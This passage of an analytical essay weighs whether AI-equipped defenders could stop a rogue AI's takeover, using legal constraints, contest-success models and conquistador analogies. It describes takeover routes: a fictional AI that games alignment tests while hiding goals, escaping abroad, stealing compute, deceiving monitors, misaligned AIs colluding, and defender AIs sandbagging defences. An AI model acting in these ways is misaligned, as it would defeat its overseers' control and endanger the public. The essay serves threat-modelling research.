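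Protection of this kind has to be in place before the attack, so moving first helps defenders only if they use the time to prepare it. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes a long-standing reluctance to spend scarce resources on threats that may never arrive.

### What the law allows a defensive AI to do

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the legal constraints on a defensive AI are "fairly hard". It assumes that the AI does what its controllers intend. Those controllers are people, companies or public bodies that have to obey the law and are liable if their AI breaks it. They could let it act illegally, but the public reaction would grow with the AI's power. It might become so strong that the AI would have to take over the world just to keep operating slightly outside the law.

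How tight they are depends on who operates the AI. The analysis compares five legal forms.

| Operator | What its AI could do | Where its powers end |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients against clear attackers | Has few options outside the clients' own servers |
| Police | Use wider powers against lawbreakers | Needs a crime first, and stops at the border |
| Army | Act abroad | Must follow the law of war, can't normally act against citizens, and may start a conflict |
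| Security service | Run secret operations, perhaps outside local law | Risks escalation if another country finds out |
| Sovereign | Take any action the constitution allows | Needs political control or a democratic mandate |

If an AI gained power without committing a crime, for instance by persuading people to give it control, the police would have no reason to act. Defenders can easily get permission to stop an AI that has turned against its owner, but not one whose owner wants it to take over or doesn't believe it is dangerous, unless that AI breaks the law somewhere the police have authority.

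But most of the routes to power in earlier sections involve an obvious crime early on, such as stealing money or breaking into servers. National borders are likely to be the bigger obstacle for defenders, since an escaped AI can rent machines in a country that won't help them. The law hardly restricts a developer that finds a rogue AI on its own computers, since the developer can switch the AI off without anyone's permission.

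Legal constraints may also be easier to change than the analysis suggests if the defenders have time. Governments have changed ordinary rules quickly in wars and epidemics, and they might do so for a rogue AI once enough people believed the threat was real. The analysis acknowledges that laws could be made more permissive, but warns that such laws could be dangerous in themselves and hard to pass. It seems reasonable to treat the constraints as adjustable over several months but nearly fixed over a few days, so defenders would have to respond to a fast attack under the existing rules.

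Lawful status also brings advantages. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* lists money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities, but doesn't measure them. These advantages could be large. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a government can ask them to cut off a customer. A rogue AI would have to hack or deceive all five to get the same result.

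Defenders who are allowed to use a strong AI may still not have one working. In late 2025, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by three authors at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found that the American defence establishment had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its most important needs. It attributed this to a shortage of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement. Private defenders can have similar trouble, as Hugging Face did when safety filters blocked its requests.

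### Whether one lost domain breaks the whole defence

Defenders usually rely on several imperfect layers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This is often called the Swiss cheese model. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that such a defence can fail all at once. Under its "single domain theorem", an attacker who wins in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover defeats the whole defence. The domains it considers include hacking, manipulating people and inventing new technology.

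As stated, the theorem is true by definition, because if winning in a domain is enough to take over, then an attacker who wins there takes over. The theorem matters only if such a domain exists, and the analysis's own worked example suggests otherwise. In it, a fictional logistics AI called LogiCore-7 completely beats its developer's alignment tests while hiding a goal of controlling its network. It plants spare copies of itself and gets into control systems at partner warehouses. But separate security software detects unusual encrypted traffic and the use of known weaknesses, and another monitoring system detects that the AI is using too much computing power. Human operators then isolate the servers and shut the AI down.

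The story was written to show layered defence working, so it isn't evidence that layers would work in practice. It does show how much an AI would have to achieve if it relied on a single domain. The paper's strongest candidate for such a route is an extremely deadly bioweapon. It rates biology as strongly favouring attackers, though it calls its ratings speculative. But such a weapon wouldn't give an AI the power stations and chip factories it needs to survive without people. The AI could use the weapon for extortion instead, but it would need skill in several domains to make the threat believable, stay hidden or protected while governments searched for it, and keep them obedient for years.

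Suppose an attack has five steps and the defenders have an even chance of stopping each one. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI that could get past the defenders 90% of the time at each step would succeed in about 59% of attempts. Layered defenses therefore help a great deal against an attacker of similar ability but much less against one that is far more capable. The steps may also not be independent, because an AI that can deceive one monitoring model can probably deceive another with similar training.

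Repetition also helps the attacker. If each attempt has about a 3% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 47% chance of at least one success. A failed attempt usually exposes the AI, which makes its next one harder, but different rogue AIs could each make a first attempt. The analysis predicts that some will strike early despite poor odds, because an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has little to gain by waiting. Early attackers would be closer to the defenders in ability, so they would probably lose, and defenders would learn from their attempts which layers had failed.

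The single-domain argument is better as a warning about routes to takeover than about domains. Defenders can withstand losing a layer, and even being worse than the attacker at some important skill, as long as they can still block a step on every route.

### Byrnes's reasons for doubting the good AIs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued in a 2023 public debate that good people would use powerful good AIs to stop bad people's powerful bad ones. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, answers in *Munk AI debate* that this fails if no powerful good AIs exist, which is possible if nobody has learned to align them. In a critique of LeCun's research plan, Byrnes says this could happen if researchers finish every part of a powerful AI except the part that makes it care about people, intending to solve that later. They might even publish how to build the rest. Anyone could then build a callous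 AI before researchers knew how to build a friendly one to fight it.

In this case we can learn little about the capability gap from the total amount of AI in the world, because defenders cannot use an AI that no one can trust.

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly AIs with the broad abilities of people) would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack is easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs, defenders have limited resources, and the surest protection is to prevent bad AGIs from existing. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

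Better alignment research wouldn't remove all of these reasons. A good AI may know how to stop an attack and still have to wait while people decide whether to believe it. A more capable AI may have to wait longer because its plans are harder to check.

The remedies Byrnes considers feasible are extreme. One is to prevent anyone from building AGI, by force if necessary. Another is to defend the world with friendly but "non-corrigible" AGIs, which don't accept correction from people. A third is to build an enormous defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks none of them is likely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI aggressively and partly because a mistake could be disastrous. The dilemma is clearest with the non-corrigible defender, which could act as fast as the attacker only because people had given up the power to stop it if they had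 misjudged its goals.

Byrnes's argument is weaker for the AI of 2026. Defenders already get useful work from imperfectly aligned models. Hugging Face's AI-based defences, for example, helped to detect the July intrusion. A model doesn't need to care about people to read logs, and people can check much of what it reports. Byrnes was also thinking of future systems quite unlike today's language models. His argument becomes much stronger once defenders need an AI to make large decisions they cannot check.

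### Buterin's critique of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the leading AIs, which develop their own goals while winning the trust of the company and the government. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 takes over the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

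Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote a critique of AI 2027 that accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it, with replies from the scenario's side, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences hardly improve, even though the same world has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

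Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut disease transmission fourfold, tests that immediately tell people they are infected might cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system might cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so with these protections each case would lead to at most one new case and measles would stop spreading. This assumes that nearly everyone has all three protections and that none makes another redundant. An AI designing a disease would also know about the air filters. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already in a comfortable position.

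Buterin is also optimistic about cybersecurity. An AI that is excellent at finding flaws helps attackers at first, but software developers can eventually run the same kind of AI on their code before release, leaving little for an attacker to find. Buterin cites a falling trend in bug rates compiled by an AI research tool. This is thin evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on it, only on developers having an AI about as good as the attacker's. Buterin also wants people to have a loyal AI running on their own devices to protect them from manipulation. A superhuman persuader would then face a person with an adviser only slightly less capable than itself.

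The defences work only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local bodies responsible for physical security, cannot disable their defences by hacking, and does not control public information so completely that nobody tries to prepare. For the same reasons, Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. A central system for hunting rogue AIs would be valuable to any AI that captured it.

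Kokotajlo accepts that a real conflict would be messier than the scenario and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defences. But Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence will need to be handled like murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. Hardening may also not decide the outcome, since France could protect its power grid from hacking and still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

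Kokotajlo mainly disagrees about who would build the defences. The worse ending gives little detail about what happens to rival AI companies, but Kokotajlo imagines that in 2028 the leading companies and their AIs absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, so nobody has an aligned AI that is only slightly behind. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that some people have already developed psychosis after long conversations with chatbots, and nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it. This is only one example, but it shows that a defence can be technically possible and still be missing when people need it.

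### The gap that each side assumes

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too much for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, even during very fast progress, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI. He expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months. The researcher Tom Davidson replies that a six-month lead seems fine, because the factories, drones and other physical equipment for a takeover would take years to build.

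They may be thinking of different parts of the contest. An AI can use a six-month lead immediately to find software flaws or influence a politician. It can't get the full benefit of that lead in a three-year construction project, and the defenders can respond during the work. But filters and sensors take years to install too. In the scenario, people trust the leading AI and help it build its factories, so they have no obvious reason to hurry with the defences. Davidson's reply therefore works best if the defenders start preparing before they know they have an enemy.

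The capability gap between two AIs depends on how fast AI is improving, as well as on the lead in months. If capability doubles once a year, the leading AI is about 1.4 times as capable as one six months behind. If it doubles every month, the leading AI is 64 times as capable. People disagree about lead times partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research.

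| Position | Assumption about the capability gap | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-stealing assumption | Close to zero for equal resources | Defenders hold most resources and can't be beaten by threats or surprise |
| Symmetry thesis | Defenders must have the attacker's capabilities, though perhaps at a different level | Few defences work without those capabilities |
| Byrnes | Potentially very large, because good AI may not exist | People can't align powerful AI in time, or don't trust it enough |
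| Buterin | Small, with the second-best AI close behind | Defenders control local security and start early |
| Kokotajlo | Likely to be too large in a fast race | The leader absorbs or outpaces its rivals |

The dominance doctrine, as Miotti of the organisation ControlAI calls it, is the opposite extreme from the strategy-stealing assumption. It predicts that the first actor to create sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise its opponents' defences. The prediction assumes a large gap between the first actor and its opponents, so it can't be used to show that such a gap will arise. If the second actor is three weeks behind, being first may bring little advantage.

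### Whether the defenders' AI would take their side

All these estimates assume that the defenders' AI works for the defenders. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, points out that in *AI 2027* the defensive technology would come from AIs, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a certain filter or vaccine would ruin the coalition's plan, those AIs could produce a poor version or not invent it at all. One reader suggested that the AI might supply filters that stopped every virus except its own.

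Davidson thinks OpenBrain's staff might catch their AIs holding back. They could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have grounds for suspicion and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would agree on what the omission meant. He says OpenAI isn't doing everything outside experts would recommend to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and few people take that as proof of bad intentions. The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden replies that a company united in wanting the defences would have far more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepts this but expects OpenBrain's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to worry.

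Davidson's test looks useful for defences that human experts can still think of and judge. It becomes less useful as the AI becomes more capable than those experts, because they won't know what is missing.

Using AIs from several companies might not solve the problem. Finnveden expects that several superintelligences, if all were misaligned, could cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the gains. They would need ways to trust one another, and overseers could try to interfere. Davidson argues that people can compete for the AIs' loyalty. People can offer payment through legal institutions they are committed to upholding, whereas even other AIs would have reason to doubt an AI that plans to lie and break the law. A single AI that accepted the offer could expose the rest. Obeying rules would then directly help the defenders, because it makes their promises easier to believe.

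Finnveden thinks such offers are worth trying but sees a less than 50% chance that humans would make a good enough one, even if it would prevent a takeover. A few individuals would find it hard to give an AI legal rights that later governments couldn't take away. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, doubts that any deal with a superintelligence could work, because people couldn't check that it would keep its side. That objection is strong for an AI far beyond human ability, but Davidson's plan is more plausible for earlier systems, which might want something modest and still have reason to fear discovery.

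Disloyalty among the defenders' own models would change the balance faster than almost any improvement in the rogue AI itself. Suppose defenders hold 99% of the world's computing power, the rogue AI holds the other 1%, and half of the defenders' share runs models that would side with the rogue AI. If those models change sides and keep control of their machines, the rogue AI's share rises to 50.5%, and the ratio of the defenders' computing power to the rogue AI's falls from 99 to just under 1. The capability gap may also widen, because the defenders have to fall back on the best model they still trust. Having many AI companies protects against this less than their number suggests, because they train their models with similar methods and data.

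## Calculating the gap at which the rules decide the outcome

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether defenders could survive a six-month lead, but neither calculates the answer. Calculating it requires a rule that turns the strengths of two sides into a chance of winning. Economists call such a rule a contest success function and use it to study lawsuits, elections, lobbying and wars.

### From strength to a chance of winning

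The economist Gordon Tullock made the most common form popular through work on lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes it as

p₁ / p₂ = (C₁ / C₂)^m

where each p is one side's chance of winning and each C is what that side puts into the contest. If m is 1, a side that puts in three times as much as its opponent wins three times out of four. If m is 3, it wins 27 times out of 28. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, interpret this exponent as the amount of noise in the contest. When it is near zero the contest is a lottery, and as it grows the stronger side becomes certain to win.

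One side may also use its resources better than the other. Hirshleifer notes that each side's contribution can be multiplied by an effectiveness coefficient. A more capable AI gets more out of each computer or dollar, so this coefficient is a natural way to represent capability.

### The break-even formula

The model below is an illustration, not a prediction about any real AI. It uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy.

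Give the rogue AI one unit of resources and the defenders R units, so that R is the resource ratio. With a restraint factor of L, the defenders' strength is L × R. The rogue AI has a hiding factor of H, and a capability gap of G, written as a ratio, multiplies the value of its resources by G^b. Its strength is therefore H × G^b. The odds are even when the two strengths are equal:

G^b = L × R / H

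The exponent b measures how strongly capability multiplies resources. If b is 1, doubling an AI's capability has the same effect as doubling its resources. If b is 2, it has the same effect as quadrupling them.

Suppose defenders have 1,000 times the rogue AI's resources, the rogue AI has no need to hide (H = 1), and b is 1. Unrestrained defenders break even against an AI 1,000 times as capable as their own. If their rules let them use only a tenth of their strength, they break even at a gap of 100. The rules therefore change the likely winner only when the gap is between 100 and 1,000. With or without the rules, the defenders are favoured below that range and the rogue AI is favoured above it.

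The table gives the rogue AI's chance of winning at various gaps, first for the simplest ratio form (m = 1) and then for a contest where luck matters less (m = 3).

| Capability gap | Unrestrained, m = 1 | Restrained, m = 1 | Unrestrained, m = 3 | Restrained, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 23% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 300 | 23% | 75% | 3% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 50% | 99.9% |
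| 3,000 | 75% | 97% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The break-even points are the same for both values of m, because equal strengths always give even odds. But m determines how much the rules matter outside the band. In the noisier contest, restraint raises the rogue AI's chance at a gap of 30 from 3% to 23%, which would be alarming if the prize were control of the world. The rules make no difference outside the band only when luck plays almost no part.

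The value of b matters more. With b at 2, restrained defenders break even at a gap of 10 and unrestrained ones at about 32. With b at 0.5, the figures are 10,000 and 1,000,000. Strong multiplication therefore makes the danger start at a smaller gap and narrows the band. If the gap doubled every year, it would cross the band in a little over three years with b at 1, but in about 20 months with b at 2. Lawmakers would have that long to notice that the rules had begun to decide the outcome and to change the rules.

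### Hiding and restraint pull in opposite directions

The calculation so far assumes that the rogue AI does not have to hide. Restraint by the defenders lowers the break-even gap and hiding by the rogue AI raises it, so the two effects cancel when L and H are equal. If each side can use a tenth of its strength, the break-even gap is 1,000, the same as if neither had any limits. If the rogue AI can use only a twentieth while the defenders can still use a tenth, the break-even gap rises to 2,000.

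In this model, the objection that the limits disappear is largely the claim that H rises towards 1. With L at 0.1, a rise in H from 0.01 to 1 cuts the break-even gap from 10,000 to 100, even if the rogue AI gains nothing else. But H can't rise above 1, so an AI gets this benefit only once. Beyond that, the objection depends on the gap growing or on the rogue AI acquiring resources, which reduces R.

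People who make the reply would ask why H is rising. If detectors also improve as AIs get better at hiding, H depends on the gap. For example, if H is one thousandth of G until it reaches 1, unrestrained defenders still break even at a gap of 1,000, but restrained defenders break even at about 316, rather than the 100 at which they would against an AI with no need to hide. If H instead rises with absolute capability, because better disguises beat any detector, the break-even gap falls even while the defenders keep pace with the AI.

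The two factors may also change at different speeds. An AI that attacks openly stops hiding, so its H jumps to 1 at once, while L rises over months as governments relax their rules. If both factors started at 0.1, the break-even gap would fall from 1,000 to 100 on the first day of the attack, and recover to 500 only when emergency laws had raised L to 0.5. Defenders would be most vulnerable in the first few weeks. If legislatures approved emergency powers in advance, to take effect only after an attack, they would shorten this period without loosening the rules in normal times.

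### When skill cannot replace machines

The formula treats capability as a substitute for resources, so an AI with one computer and enough skill can match any number of computers. This is reasonable for some work, such as finding a flaw in a program, where one good idea may achieve more than a year of mediocre searching, but it poorly describes work such as running a chip factory.

Jia and colleagues note that the "effort" in a contest can combine many inputs, as when an army combines soldiers, weapons and supplies. If a rogue AI's strength likewise depends on skill and machines together, and even perfect skill can get no more than 50 times the normal output from a machine, then an AI with one unit of machines can never exceed a strength of 50. Restrained defenders with a strength of 100 would remain favourites, however large the gap, until the AI acquired a second unit.

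The ceiling may be much lower. If skill and machines are equally important and strength is their harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the smaller of the two), an AI that starts with one unit of each can at most double its strength by increasing its skill alone. Economists call such inputs complements rather than substitutes. Time can also be a complement, when an experiment takes three months however clever the researcher is.

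If capability and machines are complements, the outcome depends on whether the AI can get machines. Suppose the defenders have 1,000 machines and the rogue AI has one, and it steals 90, or 9% of theirs. It now has 91 and they have 910, so the resource ratio has dropped from 1,000 to 10. Defenders who can use only a tenth of their strength would then break even at a capability gap of 1, which leaves them no margin against a rogue AI as capable as their own. The hard part for the AI would be carrying out the theft with its one original machine and then keeping what it took, since the owners would notice and could cut the power.

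A rogue AI would probably need to do some tasks of each kind. It may be able to break into a data centre through skill alone, but it would need the data centre's machines for whatever it did next. The simple formula fits the break-in fairly well, but it overstates what the AI could do before it broke in.

### What happens when both sides grow

The ratio form has another convenient property that may be false. If both sides become ten times stronger, their chances stay the same. Hirshleifer describes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths:

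p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here k sets how much each unit of difference matters. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information, while the difference form suits contests with refuges, poor information and exhausted victors. Hunting a hidden AI seems closer to the difference form. Equal strengths still give even odds, so the break-even formula still holds, but the odds now change when two unequal sides grow by the same factor. With k at 0.02, a side with a strength of 30 has about a 20% chance against a side with 100. If both grow tenfold, its chance falls below one in a million. In the ratio form, it would stay at 23%.

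Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model the offence-defence balance as a function of what each side invests, so the ratio an attacker needs can change as both sides spend more. Earlier writers often described the balance as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence. In several kinds of conflict, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that growth in investment first favours the attacker and later the defender.

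Their clearest example is the search for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is the number it finds multiplied by the share the defenders have missed:

- With 10 units of effort on each side, the attacker gets 9 zero-days.
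- With 50 units each, it gets 25.
- With 90 units each, it gets 9 again.
- With 100 units each, it gets none.

An attacker with ten times the defenders' effort does much better at first, getting 90 zero-days when the defenders put in 10 units of effort and 50 when they put in 50. But it too gets none once they put in 100. By then the defenders have found every flaw, so no capability gap is large enough for an attacker to win using zero-days.

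Restraint also has a different effect in this model, because it delays the defenders' safety rather than preventing it. Suppose the defenders have 100 units of capacity, enough to find every flaw, but disclosure rules, approvals and a duty to keep services running let them use only 10. They then leave 90 flaws, and the rules decide the outcome even against an attacker no more capable than they are. If the defenders survive until their capacity grows to 1,000 units, a tenth of it will be enough to find every flaw.

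The calculation assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and that effort stays equally productive. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the overall pattern held under reasonable changes to the last two assumptions. Defenders do better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely when both use similar AI models. New flaws are a more serious problem, because defenders have to find them faster than programmers create them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the favourable later phase depends on companies spending money on defence.

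The same thing happens on a battlefield with limited room. In one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples, an attacker can strike at any of ten points and needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. Each point has room for only so many troops. Once the defender can fill every point to half its capacity, an attacking army of any size fails because it can't fit enough troops at any one point.

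Growth helps defenders in this way only if they can eventually cover every line of attack and doing so stops the attack. Missile defence doesn't seem to meet these conditions. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target and defenders fire two at every missile, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 2 or 3 out of 10 but 250 out of 1,000. Interceptors would get in one another's way long before they were dense enough to block every missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure about drone swarms, because drones can hover and coordinate better than missiles.

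For a rogue AI, the answer probably depends on the route it takes. Defenders might find nearly every flaw in an important piece of software, but they have no comparable list of all the ways to deceive an employee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

### Models of AI and cyber risk from 2026

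Several economic models published in 2026 drop assumptions that the simple formula makes, such as a fixed number of weaknesses. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) considers defenders who keep testing an AI system and repairing what they find. If there are 1,000 possible attacks, each with at least a 1% chance of discovery in every round of testing, about 1,150 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of having fixed them all. This assumes that repairs work and that later updates don't undo them. But language models accept longer and longer inputs, which keep making new attacks possible. The defenders can then eventually fix every particular attack and still always have some attack open, which a persistent rogue AI could look for.

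Majumdar and Chavan also model a race to find a weakness. The attacker's chance of finding it first is its search rate divided by the two sides' combined search rates, which is Tullock's simplest form again. The attacker's gain depends on how long it can use the weakness before the defenders repair the damage. A rational attacker gives up when the defenders' rate of discovery multiplied by their rate of repair reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of the attack and the attacker's search skill, and falls with the cost of searching.

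This makes slow approval look especially harmful. If defenders are just good enough to deter an attack, a rule that makes their repairs ten times slower makes the attack worth trying, and it succeeds about 68% of the time. Equal progress helps the defenders. If AI makes discovery, repair and the attacker's search all ten times faster, the product of the defenders' two rates rises a hundredfold while the threshold rises only tenfold. That advantage disappears if the cost of searching also falls tenfold, as it might for an AI using stolen computers. Defenders may also decide that deterrence costs more than the damage it would prevent, which is a sensible choice for a company facing thieves but a bad one if the damage could include losing control of AI.

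In the simple formula, an attacker's greater capability doesn't change the defenders' strength. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, assumes that an attacker's AI also makes the defenders' AI less effective, for example by learning to evade its detectors. Defenders who have deployed more AI have more effectiveness to lose. If a rogue AI's capability multiplied its own strength and divided the defenders' by the same factor, the effect would be the same as raising b from 1 to 2, and the band would fall to between 10 and 32.

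Bono is more encouraging about defenders who share information. If an organisation has 100 systems to protect and a fixed capacity to analyse warning signs, spreading that capacity across them makes attacking 100 times more effective relative to defending than it would be with a single system. If a warning on one system is fully useful on all the others, this disadvantage disappears. Even if a warning is only a tenth as useful elsewhere, the factor falls from 100 to about 9. Bono argues, outside the formal model, that organisations will share too little because each bears the burden of sharing while others get most of the benefit. Data privacy laws could reduce sharing further, in which case the restraint factor would be lower for detection than for other work.

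*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an arms race between attackers and defenders who both use AI agents. Removing a dangerous power from a system, such as an agent's authority to make payments, keeps working as attackers improve, as the seL4 proof does, while detection has to keep up with them. Nagaraj and Lee also find that spending more on detection can push attackers towards methods that the defenders can't detect. A large monitoring budget would therefore be weak evidence of how wide a gap the defenders could safely allow.

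The restraint factor might fall as AI improves. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that gives more capable AI wider access to its systems, so that a breach does more damage. With breach losses set at 9 and the company's readiness for AI at 10, in the model's units, the most profitable amount of AI falls from 6 to 3 as capability rises from 1 to 4. It starts to rise again only when capability passes 9. The modeled company uses AI for ordinary business, but a security team would face much the same choice before letting a powerful model change settings across its network. Better access controls reduce the effect because they let the company use a capable model without giving it so much authority.

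None of these models gives a value for b or a break-even gap for a real rogue AI. Majumdar and Chavan's attacker wants a profit, Bono's defenders protect computers, and Choi's company has no opponent with plans of its own. The models are most useful for showing which simplifications matter. Slower repair, eroded defences and cautious deployment lower the gap that restrained defenders can withstand, while shared warnings and permanent fixes raise it.

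### The numbers nobody has measured

The resource ratio is the easiest quantity in the formula to estimate, since analysts can count chips and money. But it should include only resources that defenders could use against the AI, and most of the world's chips are being used for other work.

Nobody has measured the restraint factor for defenders facing a rogue AI. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) comes closest to measuring one small part of it, using live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When defenders had to keep their services running, the difference between their success rate and the attackers' was not statistically significant. This suggests that a realistic duty can matter without necessarily making the attacker win. The contests left out most of what restrains real defenders, including courts, borders and the need for permission.

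The hiding factor is even harder to measure, because an AI that hides successfully leaves no record. The gap also lacks a unit. Sienicki and Sienicki define a similar gap as AI's capability minus society's capacity to control it, and say that neither has an agreed scale and that the gap gives no universal threshold for safety. Changing the scale also changes b. Squaring every score, so that 10 becomes 100 and 100 becomes 10,000, halves b. Elo ratings, which score chess players by their results, work as a scale for games, and people usually give the present gap between AI models in months. Neither converts directly into a value of G for a contest over computers, money and people.

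Researchers may not be able to determine these values from real conflicts either. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers can seldom observe effort directly, and that each side changes its effort as it learns whether it is winning. The common formulas also fit the same data almost equally well. In addition, researchers can estimate the relative strength of two groups only if each sometimes beats the other. If defenders stop every rogue AI, their record is consistent with either a narrow advantage or an enormous one. Nagaraj and Lee add that past cyber incidents are a biased guide to the worst attacks, because they come mostly from criminals seeking profit, who have little reason to cause a systemic collapse.

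The break-even gap is very uncertain because the values of L, H and b are unknown. With the resource ratio fixed at 1,000, if L can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5, H from 0.01 to 1, and b from 0.5 to 2, the gap ranges from about 3 to 2.5 billion. Measuring b would narrow this range the most, because b determines the exponent applied to the other quantities.

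## What past conflicts between unequal sides show

Past conflicts show how contests between unequal sides have turned out, though they can't be used to estimate the numbers missing from the break-even formula. In some, one side had a modest lead in skill or technology and the other had a large lead in resources. In others, one side ignored rules that its opponent mostly kept.

### Small forces against empires

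Kokotajlo takes three cases from the early sixteenth century in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his arrived to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the capital in 1520, killing many of his men. He came back the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies and took the city.

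Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised peace, captured the emperor in an ambush at their meeting, and gave orders through him and later through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. Spain gained complete control only in 1572.

By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a 1506 plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His opponents were much richer, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

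Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if it has a tiny share of the resources, has only somewhat better technology and cunning, knows little about the place and is divided by infighting. He was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls the usual picture of military takeover simplistic and says that reading more history did not change his overall opinion.

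Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He guesses that experience also helped the invaders. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for more than a century. No AI has practised taking over the world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience.

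Kokotajlo denies that he picked the cases to suit the argument, since three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a few decades can hardly be luck. That seems right, but it also means that the three are not independent, so as evidence they are closer to one case than to three.

### Disease, allies and the size of the lead

Matthew Barnett, who criticised the essay when it appeared, thinks disease was the main reason Europeans were able to conquer the Americas. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his chosen heir, which started the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. By one estimate that Barnett cites, smallpox killed 60 to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He adds that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas, but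 their people had immunity to Old World diseases.

Kokotajlo replies that accounting for disease only makes the mismatch smaller. If the conquests seemed to show that a small force can beat an opponent 10,000 times its size, but disease had already removed 90% of the opponent's strength, they would still show that it can beat one 1,000 times its size. Barnett answers that a society doesn't lose strength in proportion to its dead. If 90% of the people die, the chain of command and the food supply collapse too, and there may be no functioning state left to defeat.

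The timing supports Kokotajlo, at least in Mexico, where smallpox struck the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized their emperor and found allies against them. Kokotajlo also estimates that the share of the population that died during the conquests was closer to half than to nine tenths. The Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans, yet small bands of adventurers did not take over Europe's kingdoms. He added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three histories of the period.

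Disease played no part in Afonso's success, so such victories don't always require it. But Afonso took ports rather than whole empires, and he had better ships and more support from home than the other two. Disease did help in the two conquests that look most like a takeover.

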